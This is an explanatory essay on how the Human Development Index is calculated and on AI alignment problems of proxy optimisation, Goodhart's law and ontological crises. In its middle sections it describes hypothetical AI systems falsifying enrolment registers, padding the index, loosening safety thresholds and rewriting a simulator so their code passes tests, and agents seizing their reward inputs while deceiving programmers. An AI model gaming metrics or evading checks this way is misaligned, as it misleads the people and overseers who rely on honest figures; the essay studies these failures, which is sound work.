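# Concept extrapolation and the meaning of welfare indicators under technological change

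## What does the Human Development Index count, and what is it meant to stand for?

The Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person into a score between 0 and 1. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes it for 193 countries and territories. UNDP introduced the index in 1990, in its first Human Development Report, as an alternative to national income for judging how well a country is doing. Governments, aid agencies and newspapers have used it to compare countries ever since.

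The index consists of indicators, which are measured quantities that stand for things people value but cannot measure directly. Years of schooling, for instance, stand for knowledge and what it lets a person do. Such a proxy tracks its goal under some conditions but not others, and new technology can change those conditions. If people come to learn mostly outside schools, or if machines generate most of a country's income, the indicators may stop tracking what they stood for, and whoever uses the index has to decide what it now means. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, study a general version of this problem under the name concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept from the situations that defined it to situations where its usual features no longer occur together. Whether an AI system could do this for the HDI depends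 partly on how fully the index's makers document its arithmetic and its purpose.

### Why its founders wanted an alternative to national income

In the 1980s the usual measure of development was gross national product (GNP), roughly the market value of what a country's residents produce, divided by population. Mahbub ul Haq, a Pakistani economist and former finance minister, thought this measure had led governments to confuse a means with an end. He persuaded UNDP to publish an annual report on a different basis and brought in Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher he had known since they were students at Cambridge. GNP per person does not show who receives the money or whether it pays for clinics and schools. Sri Lankans in the 1980s, for example, lived longer than Brazilians or Saudis on a fraction of the income, and a larger share of them could read.

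The 1990 report set out the alternative: "Human development is a process of enlarging people's choices." The passage includes access to income among those choices. Hsu, Tapia and colleagues (2026) still use it to introduce the index in *Human Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a set of UNDP slides for the UN Statistical Commission.

The word "choices" rests on Sen's idea of capability, which is what a person is actually able to do or be. Sen distinguished capability from the goods a person owns, because the same possession can give two people different capabilities. A bicycle gets one person to work but is useless to another who cannot ride. He also distinguished it from what a person ends up doing. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but the person who is fasting could have eaten. On this view, development succeeds when more of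 the lives people would have good reason to want are open to them. UNDP's 2025 report keeps the idea almost unchanged. In a passage reproduced on Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* page, the goal is for people "to live lives they value and have reason to value".

Capability is very hard to measure. A survey cannot easily record whether a woman who left school at fourteen could have stayed. Sen therefore had doubts about putting the idea into one figure, and he recalled in the 1999 Human Development Report that he had told Haq so. Haq answered that only a single number, as crude as GNP, could compete with it for the attention of politicians and the press. The index they settled on leaves out much that they cared about. The 1990 report named political freedom, guaranteed human rights and self-respect among the choices people value, but the HDI has never counted any of them.

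### The four indicators

The index covers health, education and standard of living. Education has two indicators and the others have one each.

Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years that newborn babies would live if today's death rates at every age applied to them for the rest of their lives. To calculate it, a statistician imagines a large group of births, applies this year's infant death rate to them, then applies this year's death rate for one-year-olds to the survivors, and so on past the age of 100. Life expectancy is the average age at death in this group. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), which set out the full method, call the group a "hypothetical cohort". A girl born in 2025, however, will face the death rates of 2085 when she turns sixty. Life expectancy therefore summarizes one year's deaths and is a forecast only if death rates stay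 the same.

Expected years of schooling is constructed in the same way. Global Data Lab's *Subnational HDI (v10.2)*, the documentation for a version of the index that covers regions within countries, defines it as the years of schooling a child of school entrance age can expect to receive if current enrolment rates at each age persist. If every child aged 6 to 15 is enrolled, along with half of those aged 16 and 17 and nobody older, the ten full years and two half years add up to 11 expected years. The figure is calculated from enrolment, so it does not measure what the children learn.

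Mean years of schooling is the average number of years of education that adults aged 25 and over have completed. When a survey asks only for the highest level people finished, the researchers convert that level into the number of years it normally takes in that country, according to Global Data Lab's *Subnational HDI (v8.4)*, an earlier edition of the same documentation. Because the adult population turns over slowly, mean years of schooling can lag far behind expected years of schooling. In India, a child starting school can now expect 13 years of education, while adults have completed 7.3 on average, according to the latest UNDP figures reported in EdexLive's *India enters high human development category*.

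The indicator for standard of living is gross national income (GNI) per person. GNI is the income a country's residents and companies earn at home and abroad, excluding what foreigners earn inside the country. It includes company profits and government revenue, so dividing it by the population gives a national average, not the income of a typical household. UNDP expresses it at purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for differences in prices. A haircut costs less in Benin than in Denmark, so converting incomes at market exchange rates would make people in Benin look poorer than they are. The price data come from the International Comparison Program, which periodically collects thousands of prices for matched goods and services. The index quotes income in "2021 PPP dollars" because the program's most recent round, which covered 176 economies, was for 2021.

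### From four counts to one score

Years and dollars cannot be averaged as they stand, so UNDP first converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1. It does this with a fixed minimum and maximum, called goalposts:

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 20 | 85 |
| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 |
| Mean years of schooling | 0 | 15 |
| GNI per person (2021 PPP dollars) | 100 | 75,000 |

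The conversion is

index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

UNDP describes the minimums as "natural zeros" and the maximums as "aspirational targets", and gives a reason for each. The minimum for life expectancy is 20 years because no country had a lower figure in the twentieth century. The maximum is 85, which has been a realistic aspiration for many countries over the past thirty years and which Hong Kong, Monaco and San Marino have already passed. The minimum for schooling is zero because societies can subsist without formal education. The maximum for expected years of schooling is 18, which corresponds to a master's degree in most countries, and the maximum for mean years is 15, the highest value that UNDP projected for 2025. The minimum for income is only $100 because official data miss a lot of subsistence and non-market production in the poorest economies. UNDP set the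 maximum at $75,000 so that income beyond it adds nothing to a country's score. Nine countries were above that maximum in 2023.

The other ceilings work the same way. UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025) lists Iceland with 18.9 expected years of schooling and an HDI of 0.972 for 2023. The formula gives that HDI if schooling is capped at 18 years. Counting all 18.9 years would raise it to 0.980.

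For income, UNDP takes the natural logarithm of the actual value and of both goalposts before applying the conversion. Each doubling of a country's income therefore adds about 0.105 to its income index, whatever its starting income. An extra $1,000 per person would add 0.035 to the index for a country at Benin's income level and 0.003 for one at $50,000.

UNDP's own worked example is Benin in 2023, with a life expectancy of 60.8 years, 10.4 expected and 3.2 mean years of schooling, and a GNI per person of $3,806. Dividing each figure's distance above its minimum by the full length of the scale gives the index:

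| Indicator | Distance above minimum | Length of scale | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 40.8 | 65 | 0.628 |
| Expected schooling | 10.4 | 18 | 0.578 |
| Mean schooling | 3.2 | 15 | 0.213 |
| Income (in logarithms) | 3.639 | 6.620 | 0.550 |

The education index is 0.396, the average of the two schooling figures. Multiplying it by the health and income indices gives 0.1368, and its cube root is Benin's HDI, 0.515.

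The education index is the arithmetic mean of its two schooling indicators, so a country can make up for a shortfall in one with the other, at a rate of 1.2 expected years for each mean year. UNDP defends this by saying that many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are very eager to get every child into primary and secondary school. The HDI itself is the geometric mean of the three dimension indices (the cube root of their product), which is lower the more uneven they are. An arithmetic mean would have given Benin 0.525. A small gain raises the HDI most in the dimension where a country scores lowest, so adding 0.01 to Benin's education index raises its HDI about 1.6 times as much as adding 0.01 to its health index.

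Benin's score of 0.515 puts it in the lowest of UNDP's four categories, "low human development", which covers scores below 0.550. The other boundaries are 0.700 and 0.800, and scores of 0.800 or above count as "very high human development". UNDP provides worksheets with the formulas built in on its *Documentation and downloads* page, so anyone can enter a country's figures and recalculate its score.

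### The discount for inequality

Since the HDI uses national averages, a country where half the adults have twelve years of schooling and half have none gets the same mean-years figure as one where everybody has six. UNDP therefore publishes a second version, the Inequality-adjusted Human Development Index (IHDI), which marks each dimension down according to how unequally people share in it. The markdown comes from a family of inequality measures that the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970. In the form UNDP uses, it is

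A = 1 − g/μ

where μ is the arithmetic mean of the distribution and g is its geometric mean. If everyone has the same amount, g equals μ and A is zero. Take two people with incomes of $4,000 and $16,000. The arithmetic mean is $10,000, the geometric mean is $8,000, and A is 0.2. By this measure the unequal pair is no better off than two people with $8,000 each, so a fifth of the average is lost. Atkinson's family includes stricter and more lenient members, and the choice among them is a judgement about how much weight the worst-off should get.

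UNDP multiplies each dimension index by (1 − A) and takes the geometric mean of the results. Its worked example is Nepal in 2023:

| Dimension | Index | A | Adjusted index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.775 | 0.150 | 0.659 |
| Education | 0.534 | 0.398 | 0.320 |
| Income | 0.582 | 0.319 | 0.397 |
| Geometric mean | 0.622 (HDI) | | 0.437 (IHDI) |

Nepal loses 29.7% of its score. (UNDP calculates with unrounded figures, so the last digits do not always match results from the rounded ones.) Education accounts for the largest part of the loss. Nepali adults have an average of 4.5 years of schooling, but the amount varies widely among them.

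For these discounts, inequality in health means the spread of ages at death within the life table's hypothetical cohort. UNDP measures inequality in education from household surveys of adults' years of schooling, but applies the discount to the whole education index, including the half based on children's enrolment. A single person with no schooling would make the geometric mean zero, so UNDP first adds one year to everyone's schooling. For income, it has to use household income or consumption instead of GNI, because a national total doesn't show how income is distributed.

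The discount for inequality can reverse a comparison. In UNDP's table for 2023, South Africa scores higher than Kyrgyzstan on the HDI (0.741 to 0.720) but much lower on the IHDI (0.476 to 0.649). The discount lowers the world's score from 0.756 to 0.590, a loss of 22.0%. UNDP acknowledges that a country where the same people are poor, unschooled and short-lived gets the same IHDI as one where these misfortunes fall on different people. To distinguish the two cases, UNDP would need all the data on each person from a single survey, and many countries have no such survey.

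### The 2026 figures

The newest edition, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), was published on 1 December 2026 and reports that the global HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Excluding the pandemic years, that is the slowest progress since the index began. At the current pace, the world will reach the threshold for very high human development around 2060 instead of around 2030. Rising from the 2023 score of 0.756 to the threshold of 0.800 would take nine years at the old pace and more than four decades at 0.001 a year. UNDP expects the shortfall to be about 2.5 times larger in the least developed countries than in the mostly rich members of the OECD. Its press release, *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, adds that every developing region remains below its pre-2020 path.

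The world economy is still growing at its historical rate of around 2.3% a year, but expected years of schooling have fallen in nearly a third of countries, according to Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low*. Haq and Sen wanted an index that would show this sort of divergence. Iceland again ranks first and Norway second, according to IceNews' *Iceland, Norway and Denmark make top five most developed societies in 2026* (2026). The report also introduces a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries, which is not part of the HDI. Countries with low and very high HDI score almost the same on it, at 0.62 and 0.61.

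The new scores are consistent with the 2025 formula and goalposts. India, which has just entered the "high" category with a score of exactly 0.700, is a convenient test. Jagran Josh's *Human Development Report 2026* gives its four indicators as 72.5 years of life expectancy, 13 expected and 7.3 mean years of schooling, and $10,332 in 2021 PPP dollars. With these rounded figures, the 2025 formula gives 0.699. The goalpost most likely to have changed is the maximum of 15 mean years of schooling, which UNDP had justified by a projection for 2025; a maximum of 16 would have given India 0.693. Because the figures are rounded, a very small change, or two that cancel out, could still go undetected.

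### The purpose on record

UNDP treats the HDI as a proxy for what people are able to do, not just as a formula. In its technical notes on the logarithm, UNDP writes that "each dimension index is a proxy for capabilities in the corresponding dimension". From this it argues that the relation between income and capabilities is probably concave, meaning that each additional dollar does less to expand what a person can do, and that the formula should therefore use the logarithm of income. Without the premise about capabilities, there would be no reason to prefer the logarithm to plain dollars.

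The same notes contain a case where UNDP changes the scale to keep the meaning. The Gender Development Index compares an HDI for women with an HDI for men. Women live about five years longer than men on average for biological reasons, so UNDP sets the life expectancy goalposts at 22.5 and 87.5 years for women and at 17.5 and 82.5 for men. A life expectancy of 75 then gives a health index of 0.808 for women and 0.885 for men. This adjustment would be unnecessary if the index were meant to measure length of life itself. It makes sense only if life expectancy is evidence of something else, such as how well a society looks after the health of each sex.

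There are two ways to score an outcome by the HDI. A literal reading means applying the published formula and data definitions to the counts, whatever they are. A purposive reading means assessing how the outcome affects what UNDP adopted the indicators to track. In ordinary years the two readings rank countries in much the same way, so nobody has to choose between them.

The recorded purpose is useful evidence for a purposive reading, but it is limited. UNDP names each dimension in a few words and does not say which capabilities belong to it. The health dimension is "a long and healthy life", but its only indicator counts a year of illness the same as a year of health. The education dimension is "access to knowledge" in the text of the technical notes and "knowledge" in the diagrams. Where school is the main route to learning, enrolling children and keeping them there serves both goals.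 But the two phrases are different candidate readings, meaning interpretations that agree on past cases and can disagree on new ones. For example, a teenager who never opens the free, excellent tutor on her phone has access to knowledge but does not acquire it.

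## What goes wrong if an AI system is told to raise the number itself?

Suppose a government gives an AI system wide powers over its schools, clinics and budget and tells it to raise the country's HDI. This makes the score itself the goal, so the system could raise it in ways that don't make the country a better place to live. The instruction sounds reasonable because countries with high scores are mostly good places to live.

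An AI system told to raise the index could improve people's lives by vaccinating children, training teachers and paving roads to markets, which would raise life expectancy, schooling and income. It could also change what the index counts. It might fill classrooms with pupils who learn nothing, get the statistics office to accept an hour on a phone app as a day at school, or drop the worst-off people from the population figures. Or it could corrupt the data, for example by reporting pupils who do not exist. The formula would return the same number in each case, even though only the first approach makes people better off.

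The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that AI researchers largely agree that a system should not follow instructions this literally. In one of his examples, developers trained an agent to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and it learned to go round in circles because that earned more points than finishing the race. Gabriel warns that maximising even an almost correct proxy may lead to an outcome that is disastrous by the standard people really hold.

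### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, when he observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. If a central bank restricts one measure of money, lenders can move their business into forms of credit outside the definition. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated Goodhart's law more generally: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to the tests that developers use to compare AI models. A test is valid only while its scores correlate with the ability it is meant to measure, and that correlation weakens when developers train their models for the test.

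A correlation in past data is therefore weak support for maximising a proxy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this formally for a proxy M and the thing people value, V. Even if M and V rise together across past cases, the policy with the highest expected M need not have the highest expected V. People in countries with more years of schooling do know more, but those countries also tend to have trained teachers and enough textbooks, which an order to add years does not supply. The paper adds that some proxies remain reliable when optimised and that more optimisation is not always harmful. The result depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting.

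### Nepal's score by enrolment alone

UNDP's figures for Nepal in 2023 give a sense of how much room the HDI leaves. Nepal had 13.8 expected years of schooling, against a ceiling of 18. Since the figure comes from enrolment rates, an AI system could close the gap by keeping every young person on the register of a school or college into their early twenties. With UNDP's formula and everything else unchanged, the result is:

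| | Nepal in 2023 | With 18 expected years |
|---|---|---|
| Health index | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Expected schooling index | 0.767 | 1.000 |
| Mean schooling index | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Education index | 0.534 | 0.650 |
| Income index | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| HDI | 0.622 | 0.664 |

The gain of 0.042 equals more than eight years of progress at the world's pre-2020 pace. Nepal could achieve the same gain by raising GNI per person from $4,726 to about $10,900, which would take 17 years at 5% growth, or by raising life expectancy from 70.4 to about 81 years.

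Some of the extra students would probably learn something, but the score would be the same if none of them did. The same is true of the inequality-adjusted index (IHDI). UNDP calculates the index's education discount from the schooling of adults, so extra enrolment would leave the discount unchanged and raise Nepal's IHDI from 0.437 to about 0.47.

### A model of an incomplete goal

Empty enrolment could also do harm, because four more years of students would have to share scarce teachers and classrooms with the children already there. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of diversion of resources mathematically.

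The model describes the world by L attributes. A person wants more of each, so their true utility, U, rises with every attribute. A cost function, C, also rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person cannot list everything they care about, so they give the machine a proxy that names only J of the L attributes. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

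Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles, every unnamed attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a named attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled yet.

Their illustration is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. As the machine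 shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four stand at 5. But the proxy is then only 10 and can still rise, so the machine continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1, the other two are at zero, and utility has fallen to 14.1.

Optimising the incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level if two further conditions hold. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction is either infeasible or undesirable. (Mathematically, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and reach any given level of utility must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) The second is that at least one unnamed attribute has a low enough minimum value.

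The HDI fits much of this description. It leaves out political freedom, clean air and what pupils learn, all of which compete for money or attention with the things it counts. But the proofs assume that more of a named attribute always raises the proxy, whereas the HDI caps each indicator at an upper goalpost. Income above $75,000 or a nineteenth year of schooling does not raise a country's score. A system that had brought all four indicators to their ceilings would have no further reason to take resources from anything else, but even Iceland, with an HDI of 0.972, has not reached that point.

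Income raises a separate difficulty, because Haq and Sen regarded it as a means to other things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either stay at an intermediate goal or go on to a final one. Reaching the final goal brings a large reward but commits the agent to a long period with no reward. If the proxy gives even a twentieth as much reward for being at the intermediate goal, the agent gets more on average by staying there forever. A system rewarded for national income might likewise keep investing and never spend the proceeds on clinics.

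### Objections to the conditions

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the result about unnamed attributes but thinks that compactness does not explain when proxies fail. He considers a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y, where true utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit the feasible states to those with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each. A machine that maximises happiness alone will raise x to about 4.25 and reduce y to zero. If the world started at (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), utility rises from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty can fall by only 2 before it reaches zero, while happiness rises by about 2.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why utility falls in one and rises in the other.

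Neth also considers compactness too demanding, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Compressing x + y into a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't change the ranking of states. The machine then does the same damage as before, but compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every best feasible state has at least one unnamed feature above its floor. If so, maximising the proxy cannot lead to the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance, which is stronger, requires that some unnamed feature is above its floor today and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Under this condition, the machine must eventually leave people worse off than they started, because it drives all unnamed features to their floors. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better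 to worse, so it is easier to apply to human development, where there is no agreed scale for capability.

Nepal would meet Actual Balance if its pupils now learn something in a school year and no gain in enrolment, income or lifespan could make up for their learning nothing. Many people would accept that claim, or a similar one about freedom from arbitrary arrest. But a country that wastes much of what it has resembles the world at (2, 2), and even a crude attempt to raise its HDI might help it. The theorems also describe only where optimisation ends, not when gains turn into losses, and they leave out uncertainty and other people's reactions.

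The HDI also differs from the proxy in the website example. Revenue was one of the things the designers wanted, whereas a year of enrolment has little value apart from what it leads to. Neth calls the second kind a correlated proxy. He points out that the result about floors still applies, because its proof requires only that the proxy rises with the features it includes. The result also suggests that the correlation disappears when a machine optimizes the proxy because the machine takes resources away from the feature people cared about.

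### How far to push a proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. If the machine can hold every unnamed attribute constant, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, the person can keep replacing the proxy, each time naming the attributes that matter most at the time. This works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Neth replies that both remedies require people to measure things they adopted a proxy to avoid measuring. He prefers to stop optimising when life seems to be getting worse, but concedes that the harm may come late or have another cause. With the HDI, the harm could come very late. UNDP's 2025 report contained figures for 2023, and if pupils learn nothing today, the effect on how hospitals are run may not appear for another twenty years.

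A designer might hope instead to write a proxy good enough to withstand any amount of pressure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information that would take. Their lower bound has the form

information needed ≥ D / p

where p is the greatest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. In a complex world p is tiny, because most outcomes one could describe in advance turn out to be unattainable, and the designer has to specify a vast number of alternatives. The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays out of reach. The assumption is still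 severe, since people do judge new cases by their likeness to old ones.

The same work contains a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, some proxy optimised to a limited extent will do better than an agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, however little information the designer can supply. The law does not specify how much optimisation that is. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation becomes harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI should therefore accept a fixed limit on it. They add that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, so a system might pursue even a flawless index imperfectly. Governments have worked to raise their HDI for decades without obvious disaster, which is consistent with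 Goldilocks' law, but that record is little evidence of what would happen with a system able to optimise the index much harder.

### When officials altered an index

People have already tampered with a prominent international index. The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and many governments treated a better rank as a policy goal. In June 2020 the report's team told the Bank's management about suspicious changes to its data. The Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (27 August 2020) announced a pause in publication and a review of every change staff had made to the last five editions after the normal checks.

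The World Bank's *Statement December 16, 2020* (2020) accompanied the results and gave corrections for four countries. China should have ranked 85th rather than 78th in the 2018 edition, according to Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should not have been the most improved economy, and Azerbaijan should have been among the ten most improved. ThePrint reported that the Bank called the earlier data changes irregular because staff had made them outside the review process and the report's methodology did not justify them.

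In January 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how this had happened. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), covers China in the 2018 edition and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. The Bank's board authorised the report's release that September, according to the World Bank's *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business* (2021), and the Bank discontinued the index.

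The investigators' account of the Chinese figures includes two of the routes to a higher score. In the days before publication, staff considered adding Hong Kong's data to China's, according to a press account quoted in niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. That would have changed what the index counted. When that plan did not go ahead, they altered China's data on starting a business, legal rights in borrowing, and paying taxes. Neither step made it easier to do business in China. The Press Herald reported that WilmerHale concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and the office of its president, Jim Yong Kim, had put pressure on staff. Georgieva, who had since become head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role. The IMF's board reviewed the matter in October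 2021 and kept her in her post.

This is one case, and it concerns an index of regulation rather than welfare, but it shows that a false figure can last. The Bank published China's inflated rank in October 2017, and the team did not report it for more than two and a half years. The HDI has some protection because anyone can recalculate a score from UNDP's published inputs. But UNDP takes those inputs from other bodies, which rely heavily on national statistics, so recalculating the score would not expose a false enrolment register. An AI system that ran the education ministry would also control that register.

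Marklund and colleagues describe a similar conflict of roles in an imaginary electricity company. Its AI system aims to reduce outages and pass regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then rewrites the simulator so that its own code still passes. The researchers note that real AI agents have already edited the tests that grade their code.

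### Proposals to give AI systems better goals

Some researchers think the answer is to give AI systems a wider measure of welfare. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose a measure of human flourishing, F, with six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Each combines survey answers with other records, such as rates of illness or volunteering. Where an AI system would now maximise profit or output, Π, they would have it maximise

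R = αΠ + βF

and they want β to approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant. That would make flourishing the dominant goal only if α also became small, or if Π and F were on suitable scales.

In terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a wider measure names more attributes but still leaves some unnamed. Ruan and colleagues' six dimensions omit knowledge, which makes up a third of the HDI, although they say that others may extend the list. Many of their indicators are also correlated proxies. They acknowledge that greater use of support services can mean either that people are in more trouble or that help has become easier to get. A system rewarded for the figure could exploit that ambiguity.

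A weighted sum also allows a large profit to cancel out a serious harm, so Ruan and colleagues add rules for approving an AI project. No dimension may fall below an agreed threshold, no affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss, and the result must hold up under different weights and measures. In their hypothetical example, a company introduces AI and gets 15% more output and 12% fewer errors, but its workers lose autonomy, security and a sense of meaning. Under these rules the company would have to redesign the project. The rules are a better answer to Goodhart's law than the formula is, because people apply them from outside the system doing the optimising. Ruan and colleagues say that their measure is not ready to serve as an AI system's reward function. They have not yet calibrated its weights or tried it in the field.

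In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) favour satisficing instead of maximising. Satisficing here means meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme. Their thresholds come from the Doughnut, economist Kate Raworth's framework, which sets a minimum for social needs such as health and education and a maximum for environmental pressures such as carbon emissions. They argue that an AI system given the task of "getting us into the Doughnut" would be less likely to end in catastrophe than one told to maximise GDP.

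Thresholds remove the reward for going to extremes, much as the HDI's ceilings do, and the environmental limits protect things the HDI doesn't measure. But until a country meets the thresholds, the system still has the same incentive to take shortcuts. If the education threshold were 18 expected years of schooling, Nepal could meet it by filling classrooms with students who learn nothing, or by falsifying the register.

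## What happens to a goal when the world model it was written in is replaced?

Filling classrooms with pupils who learn nothing would make the HDI misleading, but it would still be clear which children had spent the year at school. Suppose instead that children study at home with an AI tutor, each at their own pace, and schools stop sorting them into grades. An AI system whose goal is to raise years of schooling would then have to work out what "years of schooling" refers to, if anything.

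In alignment research, a model's ontology is the set of objects, states and categories it uses to describe the world. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) studies an agent that replaces its ontology after its programmers have defined its goal in the old one, a situation he calls an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent can now predict the world better, but it can't tell which of the predicted outcomes it is supposed to prefer.

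Programmers could avoid the crisis by fixing the ontology for good, but such an agent would not be very powerful. They also cannot rely on waiting to write the goal in the final ontology, because they may not understand an ontology that the agent has learned for itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, treat a version of this as an open research problem, which they call ontology identification. They imagine rating a system by how much diamond its surroundings contain, where diamond means a certain arrangement of atoms. If the system models its surroundings as a computer program, someone has to find the atoms in that program before calculating the rating, just as they would have to find the enrolled children to calculate the HDI.

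### Goals about observations

A simpler option is to define the goal only on the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its model of the world changes, so the goal never needs translating. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc rejects the approach because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. He wants the goal to be part of the agent's utility function, not of an external system that the agent might manipulate. Soares and Fallenstein expect that the agents that do best at such goals will be those that seize control of their own inputs. They argue that punishing an agent for trying would only encourage it to deceive its programmers until it no longer had to.

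For human development, the equivalent goal would be to make the HDI figure in UNDP's next table as high as possible. That goal would stay clear however education changed, but a forged enrolment register would satisfy it completely. A literal reading of the index is a little better, because UNDP's data definitions refer to actual children and schools. But because they do, this reading doesn't avoid the crisis, since someone still has to decide what counts as a school.

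### Translating one model into another

De Blanc keeps the goal defined in terms of the world and translates it into the new model. He works with finite state models, in which the world is always in one of a limited number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor signal, whose probabilities depend on the new state.

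Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The utility function U gives a value to every state of O₀. De Blanc looks for a map, φ, from the states of O₁ to those of O₀, so that the agent can value a new state by translating it and then applying the old utility function. The new utility function is therefore

U∘φ

The map is stochastic, which means it can divide a new state among several old ones, with probabilities that add up to 1. The value of the new state is then the average of the old states' values, weighted by those probabilities.

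De Blanc chooses φ using only the structure of the two models, not the names of their states. If the models were identical apart from the names, φ should match them up perfectly, and if they were nearly identical, it should come close. He expects the two models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

He also needs a reverse map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse. Together the two maps should allow each model to simulate the other. For example, to predict what an action will do in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, use the old model to predict the result, and translate that result back. If the maps are good, this gives nearly the same prediction as using the new model directly. The two models' sensor signals should also agree.

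To measure how far two predictions disagree, de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

Here P is the true distribution, Q is the approximation, and the sum runs over all outcomes i. The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same. It rises as Q gives less probability to things that happen often under P, and it is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that can happen. If a forecaster gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads, the divergence is 0.74 bits.

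The best pair of maps is the one that minimises the total

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and A₀ and A₁ are tables of the probabilities of each sensor signal. For each pair of tables, D is the sum of the divergences for the individual starting states. (This version follows de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has an extra factor in both sensor terms, which makes the tables the wrong size to multiply.)

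### The corridor

De Blanc tried the method on one small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers the corridor has five cells.

A computer program searched for the maps by hill climbing, which means starting from random values and making small changes for as long as they improve the total. Different starting points led to different answers. This is the best φ from ten runs:

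| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

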